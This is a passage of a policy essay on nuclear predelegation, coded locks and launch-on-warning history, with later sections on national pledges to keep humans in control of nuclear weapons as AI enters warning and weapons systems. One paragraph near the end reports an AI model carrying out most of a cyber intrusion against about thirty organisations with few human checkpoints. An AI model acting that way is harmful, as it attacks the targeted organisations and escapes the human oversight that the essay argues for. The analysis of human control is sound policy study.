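Only the United States in 1948 and China before it built its silos were strict on all four points, and both had forces that were slow to use. A government that wants fast forces also has to choose between more time to decide and better information. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, reported that a president might have six minutes or less to decide, after a briefing of as little as 30 seconds. To gain time, Strategic Command, the successor to the Strategic Air Command, had begun starting the emergency procedure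 earlier, sometimes before a foreign missile had left the ground. The president then heard about a possible attack sooner, but officers knew less about it at that point. In exercises and in real incidents involving North Korea and other countries, the call often failed to reach senior advisers in time. Sometimes the president could have consulted only the head of Strategic Command.

### Whether exclusive control was a myth

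Daniel Ellsberg told Fresh Air that exclusive presidential control was "always a myth". He said it had been false since at least the late 1950s that an order with the right code could come only from the president. By his test, the rule fails if even one general is authorised to send a valid order, however narrow the general's instructions. This is the right test for what officials told the public, because Lyndon Johnson claimed in 1964 that he alone controlled nuclear use. The rule failed this test for decades. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers count up to seven senior commanders who had authority to launch nuclear weapons between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

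Part of Ellsberg's point still holds even if no commander has that authority today. The president carries a card that proves the president's identity to the Pentagon's war room. But according to Blair, the war room and other command centres, including Strategic Command, hold the codes that unlock the weapons and mark an order as genuine. Crews who receive matching codes assume that the president gave the order. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) distinguishes the authority to order a launch from the ability to carry one out. In most nuclear states, people much lower in the chain of command have that ability. The usual safeguard is to divide it so that no one can act alone.

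Historians who stress the limits on predelegation focus on how much the instructions allowed. Knight-Boyle describes Eisenhower as torn between the need for speed and the fear of giving commanders too much freedom, and William Burr has shown how closely Eisenhower edited the instructions. The written rules for retaliation were fairly strict, but they did not reassure everyone. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy warned Kennedy that an officer who faced a large Soviet attack and could not reach the White House "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

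Defenders of the system can also point out that nobody has ever used an American nuclear weapon without authority, though many officers and crews had the physical means to do so. That is good evidence about peacetime, but it does not rule out a substantial yearly risk. Forty years passed between Eisenhower's wider authorisation of 1957 and the fitting of locks to the last submarines in 1997. If the chance of an unauthorised use had been 7% a year, which no government would knowingly accept, there would still have been about a one in 20 chance of 40 years without one. The record also doesn't show how commanders would have applied the instructions in a war, because the emergencies described in the instructions never arose.

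Wellerstein treats presidential control as a norm and predelegation as an exception to it. He points out that even predelegation presumes a higher authority that held the power first and passed it down. This standard is much weaker than Ellsberg's, because it concerns only where a commander's authority came from. The written instructions easily meet it, but some officers did not. The base commander Ellsberg met at Kunsan thought his position alone gave him the right to launch. General Curtis LeMay, who built up the Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet bombers massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Eisenhower's instructions allowed retaliation, but never a first strike of that kind.

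### Coded locks

Written limits depend on officers obeying them, whereas a permissive action link stops anyone who lacks the code. *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang, 2019) describes the modern version as built into the warhead's design and allowing only a limited number of tries at the code. Even so, the link can only delay someone who has the weapon and enough time and skill.

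Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in NATO in June 1962, through National Security Action Memorandum 160. The programme received the highest national priority in March 1963, and by August officials were considering a similar device for the Minuteman missile. The locks went to Europe first because allied forces had partial control of some of the weapons there and advancing Soviet troops might have captured others. With locks, the United States could spread weapons across the continent with less fear of losing control of them.

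The locks did not end predelegation. Eisenhower's instructions applied when nobody in Washington could send an order, so they would have been useless if only the president held the codes. Feaver and Geers conclude that a commander with advance authority must have everything needed to issue a valid order, and could therefore make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below. The locks took power from pilots, crews and base commanders, but not from the generals above them. According to Feaver and Geers, General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander, had advance authority during the Cuban missile crisis to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. Four months earlier, Kennedy had ordered locks for the weapons under Norstad's command.

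Many officers resisted the locks because they feared that a device might jam or a code might not arrive in a war, and because they disliked losing their independence. But some worried about the authority that commanders already had. General Horace Wade served under Thomas Power, who succeeded LeMay at the Strategic Air Command. Wade later said that he used to worry about how many weapons Power controlled, and that Power knew he could, "under certain conditions, launch the force".

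The United States was slow to put locks on the nuclear weapons that could reach the Soviet Union from American bases. Blair dates the locks to 1970 for bombers and 1977 for missiles in silos, eight and 15 years after Kennedy ordered locks for weapons in Europe.

### The Minuteman code

Drawing on his time as a launch officer, Blair also claimed that before 1977 the lock on the silo missiles offered no protection, because the unlock code was eight zeros and every crew knew it. The LessWrong post *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* quotes his account of telling Robert McNamara, who reportedly asked, "Who the hell authorized that?" Blair's explanation was that the Strategic Air Command worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a safeguard that might block a real order.

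In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The June 1973 manual required crews to keep the eight code wheels at 00000000 in normal conditions. The launch checklist included a step for turning a switch that unlocked the missiles, but none for entering a code. In 1977 the Strategic Air Command replaced the panels, and the March 1978 manual added a step for entering an unlock code that would arrive with the launch order.

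The manuals do not fully settle the argument about the zeros. "Normal conditions" presumably meant peacetime, and Blair relied partly on his own memory for the position of the wheels during a launch. Still, a crew following a checklist with no step for changing the wheels would have launched with the zeros in place.

Where the crews got the code matters more than its exact digits. According to the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes, new equipment removed the launch-enabling code from the underground launch centres. Until then, the crews had it with them. The Air Force told Congress that crews in the 1970s needed a code from outside, but did not mention that this requirement began only in 1977. The evidence favours Blair on whether a lock kept the crews from launching their missiles.

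Before then, the main physical safeguard was the number of people a launch required. According to Lewis and Tertrais, four officers in two separate launch centres had to turn their keys together, but in some circumstances two officers in one centre could launch up to 50 missiles. Under the two-person rule, each officer was supposed to watch the other, but Blair says crews routinely broke the rule by taking turns to sleep.

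That habit led indirectly to an effective lock. The Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews and putting them on duty more often, so it decided to let one officer nap during a shift. According to the official history, the new panels were meant to prevent an unauthorised launch "while one crewmember slept". The command accepted the lock fifteen years after Kennedy's order because it made a staffing cut possible. Today, the codes needed to enable and launch a Minuteman III come from the National Security Agency and Strategic Command, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.

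### Submarines and bombers

American missile submarines went without such locks the longest. During the Cold War, a crew could have fired its missiles even after losing contact with its government, as a British crew still can. Several people had to take part. Lewis and Tertrais list the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer, and describe a double safe that the captain and executive officer must open together. Knight-Boyle reports that the Pentagon finished fitting coded control devices to the submarine missiles in 1997, six years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

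The locks made it harder for crews to act without an order, but the weapons stayed ready for use. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush went further and took the bombers off alert. Janne Nolan's *An Elusive Consensus* lists this among the measures Bill Clinton later supported, along with the withdrawal of nuclear weapons from the battlefield and most naval vessels. The bombers now carry no nuclear weapons in peacetime, so a pilot who panicked, like those Ellsberg imagined at Kunsan, would have none to drop. Blair estimates that crews would need 12 to 24 hours to load the weapons.

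Predelegation also lost much of its purpose once most battlefield nuclear weapons had been withdrawn and no Soviet army remained in Germany. Eisenhower had given the European commander advance authority so that his army could use such weapons before it was overrun.

But Bush left the Minuteman missiles on alert, so launch on warning remained possible. He could take the bombers off alert because there would probably be time to load them again in a crisis, while missiles in silos were valuable partly because they could launch within minutes.

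### Whether predelegation still exists

No public document shows when American predelegation ended, or whether all of it did. Lewis and Tertrais date the Furtherance instructions from 1957 to 1968, but Johnson revised them in 1968 rather than revoking them. Feaver and Geers mention a reported plan in 1976 to withdraw some or all of the advance authority. They add that war planners were still considering predelegation in the 1980s because they feared that an attack would cut off the president. According to a caption in Blair's 2018 article, the practice lasted through Ronald Reagan's presidency.

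The delegation for air defence has the clearest end date. The commander of NORAD held advance authority to use nuclear weapons from 1965 until 1992, according to Lewis and Tertrais. He could use only low-yield defensive weapons over American or Canadian territory or waters, and only after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. Knight-Boyle thinks this was probably the last formal delegation to end.

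Blair put the end slightly later. He wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in January 2020 that Clinton and his defense secretary, William Perry, had "quietly rolled back pre-delegation" in about 1993 but had not collected the codes that military headquarters already held. Both dates could be right if the NORAD authority lapsed first and Clinton then withdrew whatever remained. But in March 1998 the *Washington Post* reported, citing unnamed sources, that some elements of predelegation were still in force.

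Knight-Boyle concludes that presidents eventually ended predelegation entirely. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told her that officials had gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". But Feaver and Geers wrote in 2017 that nobody outside the government knew whether any advance authority survived, and Ellsberg told Fresh Air that he did not know either. The Pentagon said in 2024 that only the president may order nuclear use, but this does not prove that predelegation has ended, because officials said much the same in 1966, when Furtherance was in force. Predelegation has probably ended, but the public has to take the word of former officials and researchers for that.

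The danger that led to predelegation remains. One alternative is to protect the line of succession. Lewis and Tertrais describe how, since 1980, the government has kept one senior cabinet member away whenever the rest of the leadership gathers in one place. Feaver and Geers doubt that succession would work quickly enough in a nuclear war, or that more than a few possible successors would know how to manage one. A president who shared those doubts would have a reason to bring back predelegation, and could do so in secret.

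### Feaver's theory of control

Peter Feaver's theory is the best-known attempt to explain why some governments control their nuclear weapons more tightly than others. It distinguishes assertive control, under which the people holding the weapons cannot use them if they lose contact with the leadership, from delegative control, under which they still can. The two main influences Lewis and Tertrais cite are how quickly a government would have to use its weapons and relations between its civilian and military leaders. Leaders who fear a sudden attack have a reason to delegate, while leaders who distrust their officers have a reason not to. Because reliable information about new nuclear states was scarce, Feaver offered a general framework for predicting their behavior in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*.

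The theory fits the contrast between the United States and the Soviet Union in the late 1950s. Both governments feared a surprise attack. Eisenhower, a former general, trusted his senior commanders and gave them authority in advance to use nuclear weapons, while Soviet leaders had a special directorate keep warheads separate from aircraft.

Soviet conduct in Cuba in 1962 fits this pattern less well. Ellsberg told Fresh Air that, before Kennedy announced the blockade, Nikita Khrushchev had authorised local commanders there to use their nuclear weapons. He also said that the captain and second-in-command of a Soviet submarine decided to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships because they believed they were under attack, but a more senior officer who happened to be on board refused. If Ellsberg's account is right, Soviet leaders kept tight control of nuclear weapons at home but loosened it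 for some deployed thousands of miles away.

Narang thinks it is a mistake to give each country a single label. He says "all states delegate" the ability to use nuclear weapons at some point, but they differ in when. The United States did so in peacetime during the Cold War. Pakistan keeps its weapons disassembled in peacetime but would probably hand over usable ones early in a war with India, for fear of losing contact with its forces. China, at least until its recent changes, would have waited until very late, perhaps until after a nuclear attack. Narang's scheme describes Pakistan better than Feaver's two categories do. But it is about who is able to fire, so it is less useful for launch on warning, where the president keeps the authority but has less time to decide.

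### Other explanations

Vulnerability to attack explains much of why American leaders loosened the rule. At a National Security Council meeting in February 1956, Eisenhower asked his advisers to imagine a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack him. According to Knight-Boyle, he suggested that such a commander would use every weapon at hand. Within two months he had approved advance authority to use nuclear weapons for air defence. The vulnerability of missile silos later helped motivate launch on warning. But Soviet leaders were at least as exposed, and in the 1960s and 1970s they had no standing arrangement like Eisenhower's. McNamara's refusal to launch on warning also shows that a government can respond to vulnerability by buying forces that will survive an attack.

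Military organisations also had interests of their own. General Lee Butler, a former commander of the American strategic forces, said that official policy was to absorb the first wave of an attack, but that "at the operational level it was never accepted". Blair quotes Butler describing a system that the military had built to push the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. Resistance to coded locks and the staffing cut of 1977 also fit this explanation. The 1968 revision does not, because the chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended it even though it removed the commanders' instruction to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

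Secrecy made it easier to loosen control because presidents did not have to defend the decision. Feaver and Geers note that the government is supposed to publish presidential delegations of authority in the *Federal Register*, its official journal, but never did so for nuclear weapons. Johnson could therefore deny in an election campaign that the instructions existed. But secrecy was not essential, since the policy survived after General Earle Partridge spoke openly about his air-defence authority in 1957. Presidents also tightened control in secret, if Blair was right about Clinton. Secrecy therefore better explains why Congress and the public had so little influence on these decisions than why presidents loosened or tightened control.

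Reagan's 1981 directive on launch on warning was meant to deter Soviet planners by leaving them unsure what the United States would do. That kind of ambiguity suits predelegation poorly, because an enemy who hopes to paralyse the United States by killing the president will be deterred only if he knows, or at least suspects, that someone else can retaliate. Presidents nevertheless hid the instructions for decades. Feaver and Geers see a dilemma here, because disclosing too much might help an enemy defeat the arrangement. Some hints got out, as when Power told Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons. But the reason Eisenhower gave for secrecy, in his discussions with John Foster Dulles, was how allies would react.

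None of these explanations accounts well for when leaders tightened control again. Most did so when it would reduce readiness only slightly. The Strategic Air Command accepted a real lock on its silo missiles when that saved money, and Bush took the bombers off alert when the Soviet threat was fading. Knight-Boyle adds that better warning systems and communications had made delegation less necessary. The main exception is Kennedy's order of June 1962, which imposed locks on the weapons in Europe over military objections, less than a year after the Berlin crisis and four months before the Cuban missile crisis.

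## What governments now promise about AI and nuclear weapons

Since 2022, seven of the nine nuclear-armed governments have publicly backed the principle that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons as artificial intelligence (AI) spreads through their armed forces. In January 2021 an American advisory body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, had proposed that the main nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements that followed, and includes none from Israel or North Korea. Governments made several of these statements for the 2022 and 2026 review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

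| Date | Where | Main wording |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | British defence AI strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| August 2022 | American, British and French paper for the NPT conference | "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions |
| October 2022 | American Nuclear Posture Review | a human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" |
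| 2024 | Section 1638 of the American defence act for fiscal 2025 | the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" |
| 16 November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, after a meeting | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| November 2025 | Chinese white paper on arms control | humans take "the ultimate responsibility", with "all relevant weapons systems" under human control |
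| February 2026 | India's foreign secretary, at the Conference on Disarmament | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| Spring 2026 | Russian report to the NPT conference | "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| May 2026 | American report to the NPT conference | "in all cases – a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing" presidential decisions |

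Pakistan's position is harder to classify. In a reply to a UN resolution on military AI, it supported "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urged all nuclear powers to endorse the principle, which is slightly different from describing its own practice. It also endorsed the document from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, which repeats the Western wording about informing and executing decisions.

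Russia was apparently the last of the NPT's five recognised nuclear powers to make such a statement. *Messages from Moscow*, a commentary from shortly before the 2026 conference, calls the passage new and encouraging. Russia had been wary of the subject. In December 2024 it accepted human control as an important limit on weapons that use AI, but opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them.

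### Decisions, information and execution

Biden and Xi's promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep it while fully automating its warning system, as long as the leader made the final yes-or-no decision. India's wording, "decisions regarding nuclear weapons", is slightly broader because it could include moving the weapons or raising their alert level.

The American, British and French paper covers much more than the leader's decision. Informing that decision includes detecting missiles, judging whether an attack is real and preparing the leader's options. Executing it includes sending the order and launching. The paper therefore applies to the kinds of computers and communications links that produced the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

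How much this adds depends on which actions count as "critical". The Arms Control Association notes that governments have not agreed on definitions or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop" was written for weapons that need an operator to select and authorise each target. It suits a drone better than a warning network, where dozens of people handle information and nobody chooses a target until the end.

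The American wording also changed between 2022 and 2026. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human involved in "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. In the 2026 report, it promised to keep a human involved in informing and executing them "in all cases". The newer wording no longer mentions each critical action, so one officer reviewing the final assessment might be enough to satisfy it, even though "in all cases" sounds firmer. The change may only be loose drafting, since the Trump administration did not present it as a change of policy and the Arms Control Association treats the report as reaffirming the existing one.

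Section 1638 is the only one of these texts that a legislature passed. It sets an American policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle that carrying out the president's decisions requires human action. That principle applies once the president has decided, so it does not require a person to check the warning on which the president acts.

The other texts are declarations that a government can revise or drop. In 2023 the State Department drafted a political declaration on military AI for other countries to join. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, recalls that the first draft contained the pledge about informing and executing nuclear decisions, but the current version leaves it out.

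### The vote at the United Nations

In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution of 1 December, the UN General Assembly demanded that states keep human control and oversight of nuclear command and control systems that use AI. It urged nuclear powers to publish policies under which AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to report voluntarily on how they carry out those policies. The Assembly also expressed concern about "shortened action and response windows", a danger that the national pledges in the table leave out.

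The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

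Three of the opponents, France, Britain and the United States, had been making much the same promise since 2022. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered on behalf of all three after the committee vote, they objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, then repeated their pledge. The resolution would also have asked them to explain how they keep that pledge, though they did not give this as a reason for voting no.

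The American vote was part of a wider policy change. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024. Its delegation warned against moving towards "a global governance regime" for the technology.

Later meetings did not produce a joint commitment either. The 2026 NPT conference ended without an agreed outcome, so the Russian and American reports remained separate national statements. On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to an Associated Press story carried by 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

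### Would earlier arrangements have broken the promise?

The table applies the Biden-Xi wording and the 2022 American wording to arrangements that nuclear powers have already used or considered, to show how much each promise rules out.

| Arrangement | Human control over the decision | A human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's advance instructions | Kept | Doubtful, because a commander could decide |
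| Furtherance before the 1968 revision | Kept | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| American launch on warning, 1979 | Kept | Kept |
| Perimeter, with duty officers | Kept | Doubtful, because officers decided and missiles could launch without their crews |
| The automatic version of Perimeter that Soviet officials rejected | Probably broken | Broken |

Eisenhower's instructions could have let a general in Germany start a nuclear war if he judged that there was an emergency. His decision would have satisfied the Biden-Xi wording because he was human. The American texts are stricter because they refer to decisions "by the President", and a general who could not reach Washington would have made the decision himself.

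The American texts assume that the president decides on nuclear use, but they do not forbid anyone else to decide. An official defending predelegation could argue that a commander's launch falls outside the promise, or that the commander is executing a decision the president made in advance. McGeorge Bundy did not think the second kind of argument could justify Lyndon Johnson's public claim to sole control in 1964. The separate policy of sole authority would rule out predelegation, but presidents have secretly relaxed that policy before.

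Britain's promise of "human political control" at all times is the strictest about who decides, because it requires a politician and not just any person. It is hard to reconcile with a letter of last resort that leaves the choice to a submarine captain. The government could use the same defence again and reply that the prime minister exercised political control by writing the letter.

Furtherance shows that a human can be involved in a nuclear decision without exercising much judgment. Software carrying out the fixed orders in force before 1968 would have violated almost any reading of today's promises, but a general following the same orders would have satisfied most of those promises while destroying the same countries for the same reasons. Russia's reference to human "judgment" comes closest to addressing this problem, because the orders left the general little to judge.

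Launch on warning passes both tests in the table because the president gives the order, officers assess the warning and crews turn the keys. Neither text sets a minimum time for the decision or requires evidence beyond sensor data, so a decision made in three minutes on the basis of a satellite report would also pass.

The "informing" clause does have some value. In November 1979, officers rejected the simulated attack on NORAD's screens before anyone called the president. A system that passed the warning straight to the president would have broken the American promise. But the United States would still have kept its promise if the officers had seen only the false display and had no direct sensor reports to compare with it.

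Perimeter's duty officers also satisfied the requirement for a human decision. But after they gave the order, rockets could transmit it to missiles that launched without any action by their crews. That breaks the American wording unless one human order at the start covers every critical action that follows. The rejected version of Perimeter would have launched its command rockets unless someone stopped it in time. Specialists call this having a human "on the loop", meaning that a person can intervene but the system does not need approval. Even then, a government might argue that its leaders made the decision when they switched the system on.

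Most of these promises therefore rule out little more than a machine that decides by itself to start a nuclear war. They are still worth having, because Soviet planners seriously considered an automatic system, and a public promise would make it more embarrassing for a government to revive the idea. But keeping them requires nuclear powers to give up almost nothing they are known to have used.

### Where AI is entering

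AI is arriving mainly in the work that informs nuclear decisions. In March 2026 Richard Correll, the head of U.S. Strategic Command, told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it analyse and interpret large streams of data. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, quotes the statement as evidence of how fast the military is adopting AI. But Correll's description is broad enough to cover routine office work as well as the assessment of an attack, so it does not establish how much the president would depend on AI in a crisis.

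*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, announced plans for a system that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

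Combining data could help, but it could also remove a safeguard that worked in June 1980, when differences between the command posts' screens helped expose the error. If one AI system merges the reports and sends its conclusion to every post, the screens will match even when the system is wrong. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has warned that merging data this way may create "false confidence" in what leaders think they know.

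Isabelle Williams's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in September 2026, describes AI entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. Williams questions what human control means if leaders rely on AI assessments, or if AI speeds up events until people need it to keep pace. This is a particular problem for the American promise, because a human can be present at every stage and still have no practical way to check the software's conclusions.

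Some uses of AI fall outside the promises. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a June 2026 investigation by Daniel Boguslaw, describes AI in American systems meant to predict a missile launch and identify what to attack to prevent it. The military calls such operations "left of launch", and they can involve sabotage, cyberattacks or conventional strikes. Pledges about nuclear use do not cover them because they do not use nuclear weapons. But a government whose missiles came under attack might conclude that a nuclear war had begun. Kimball adds that using AI to track another country's nuclear forces could make that country's leaders doubt that they could retaliate, and so tempt them to strike first in a crisis.

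### Whether AI could give leaders more time

AI could plausibly make the decision to use nuclear weapons more deliberate. Agahi suggests that it could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, and spot readings that point to a broken sensor. Officers could then dismiss false alarms sooner and spend their time on credible threats.

Software that compared the display with the direct sensor reports might have rejected the November 1979 false alarm in seconds instead of almost six minutes. Saving a similar amount of time during a real attack from Soviet territory would have given the president about 20 minutes to decide instead of 14, assuming the shorter estimates of the time needed to launch the missiles.

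Faster analysis would help least when the president has the least time to decide. In the submarine attack that the Pentagon studied in 1981, there might not have been time even to send the launch order, and faster analysis could not have made up for that.

Fewer false alarms would also make each alarm more likely to be real. In the earlier illustration, a satellite alarm in a quiet year had about a 0.1% chance of being real. If AI removed nine out of ten false alarms and never discarded a real one, that chance would rise to about 1%. In the crisis example, it would rise from 9% to 50%. A president would have better evidence, but the remaining false alarms would be more convincing, and officers would have less practice at rejecting them.

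A filter can also mistakenly dismiss a real attack. Making it less likely to raise a false alarm can make this mistake more likely, so developers would face the always/never problem again when choosing the software's settings.

Nobody can test such a system on a real nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. Developers would have to rely partly on simulations, and a model trained on them might have mistaken NORAD's 1979 test data for a real attack. To avoid that error, it would have needed access to the original sensor reports and some basis for giving them more weight than the display.

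Agahi also doubts that AI would understand the political setting well enough to tell whether a launch is a threat, but this is less clear. Stanislav Petrov dismissed the Soviet alarm of 1983 partly because he expected a real American attack to involve more than a handful of missiles, and a modern AI system could easily take that into account. It is harder to know whether an officer would contradict the system when it gives a wrong assessment with high confidence. People under stress tend to trust a computer's advice over their own judgment, which is known as automation bias. Agahi cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people during the 2026 war with Iran, as a warning about acting on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them.

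### Making the promise operational

Williams proposes regular fail-safe reviews, in which independent experts look for ways a country's nuclear systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. She wants the reviews to cover AI and to question older assumptions, such as that systems behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. A good review might have prevented the June 1980 alarms by revealing that NORAD did not check its outgoing messages.

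Such a review depends on what reviewers are allowed to see, and secrecy like that around predelegation in the 1960s would make it ineffective. Software also changes more often than radars or silos, so the next update could invalidate a finding that a system was safe.

Kimball wants nuclear systems built so that AI used for early warning has no physical connection to the systems that launch weapons, and so that no nuclear action can go ahead without human approval. Like the coded locks of the 1960s, these barriers would not depend on people keeping a promise. They would stop a faulty program from launching missiles, but a president could still order a launch because the program had reported an attack.

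Kimball would therefore also keep AI out of choosing nuclear targets, both in war plans and after a nuclear war has begun. This goes well beyond the American promise, which allows software to draft the president's options as long as a human is involved. The software might plan quickly enough to give a president a less destructive option than a full response prepared in advance. But it might also make a limited nuclear strike look easier to control than it would be.

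Kimball's other proposal builds on the UN resolution. Nuclear powers would report regularly to an international group of experts on how they use AI in nuclear command and what they have done to limit the risks. Governments would probably leave out the most sensitive details, but even a general account would give outsiders something to compare with what those governments later do.

A minimum decision time would deal more directly with the weakness that launch on warning exposes. If a government had promised in 1979 that its leader would always have at least 15 minutes to decide after officers had assessed a warning, it would have ruled out launching before the first warhead landed, because the president had only about 14. A ten-minute minimum would still have allowed a launch that early in response to missiles from Soviet territory, but not to a submarine missile with a 15-minute flight, because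 sending the order and launching took about seven of those minutes.

If the minimum were long enough for proper consultation, a government would therefore have to accept that it might lose its silos. Kimball calls on nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would mean accepting the same risk. The United States has kept its option to launch under attack, and other governments could not easily verify a promise to wait. They could be more confident if the missiles were physically unable to launch quickly, as China's were when it stored the warheads separately.

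## What the nuclear record predicts for AI

Armed forces are adopting AI faster outside nuclear command than inside it. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited their assessment from two years earlier and judged that AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, such as protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack, but the department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had used AI to support intelligence and planning in the war with Iran.

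Conventional forces are therefore the better place to look for a repeat of the nuclear pattern. If the pattern holds, a military that promises human control will make its first exceptions for defence against fast attacks. It will pass authority down wherever communications fail, train for a new capability before adopting it as policy, and keep quiet about the changes so that its public rule can stay in place. Anyone making these predictions in 2026 already knows much of the evidence, so cases that don't fit deserve as much attention as cases that do.

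### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It defines these as weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop for each attack. Officials who worked on the 2023 revision described the supposed ban and the supposed requirement as myths in War on the Rocks.

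The main safeguard is a review by senior officials. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the revision, explains that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and two under secretaries had to certify that a proposed weapon met 11 extra requirements. At that point, nobody in the department had tried to get a weapon approved.

On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and required annual reviews after that. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises faster adoption of AI in systems that remain controllable and preserve clear accountability. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) asked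 how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or left less room for human judgement. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he also warned that an adversary might trigger accidents in hastily fielded weapons so that host countries would restrict American bases.

### Defence against fast attacks

Eisenhower's first advance authorization to use nuclear weapons, in April 1956, was for shooting down bombers, because a commander who stopped to ask permission might lose the chance to stop the raid. Similarly, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 exempts weapons from senior review if they defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that arrive too fast, or in too great numbers, for people to handle one by one. An operator must supervise the weapon, and it may target only objects such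 as missiles and drones, not people.

Both exceptions rest on the idea that mistakenly firing in haste at a machine in the air will probably kill few civilians. Eisenhower let an officer fire without asking the president, whereas the directive lets a weapon choose its own targets, and the officer can only intervene to stop it.

The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the directive partly wrote down an existing practice. Warships had carried guns that could shoot down incoming missiles automatically since about 1980. A better test is whether the exception grows, as Eisenhower's did. Within 13 months, he extended advance authority from air defence to retaliation against the Soviet Union, at least on paper.

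The exemption in the directive has grown more slowly. The 2023 revision extended it to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, where no crew's life is at stake. In November 2026 Hegseth issued guidance meant to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). That should put more defensive weapons in the field sooner, but faster purchasing does not in itself change who decides to fire them.

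Cyberattacks may create stronger pressure to loosen human control. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes an operation that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. A model carried out most of an intrusion against roughly 30 organisations, and people stepped in at only a handful of points. Defenders who needed human approval for every countermeasure would struggle to keep up. Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyber operations.

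Erskine and Miller (2026) name automated self-defence as one of two general ways AI could enter a state's decision to go to war. Automatically blocking an intrusion is a modest step, but a system that also strikes back could start a conflict that no leader chose. Eisenhower had the same worry about how a commander would respond to a torpedoed carrier.

### Weapons that lose contact

According to Daniel Ellsberg, officers in the Pacific often lost contact with Hawaii, and when they did, they could act on their own. Drone pilots in Ukraine have a similar problem. Both sides jam the radio links between pilots and attack drones, and a drone often loses contact in the last stretch of its flight. Manufacturers have responded with software that keeps following the target the pilot marked and completes the attack without the pilot.

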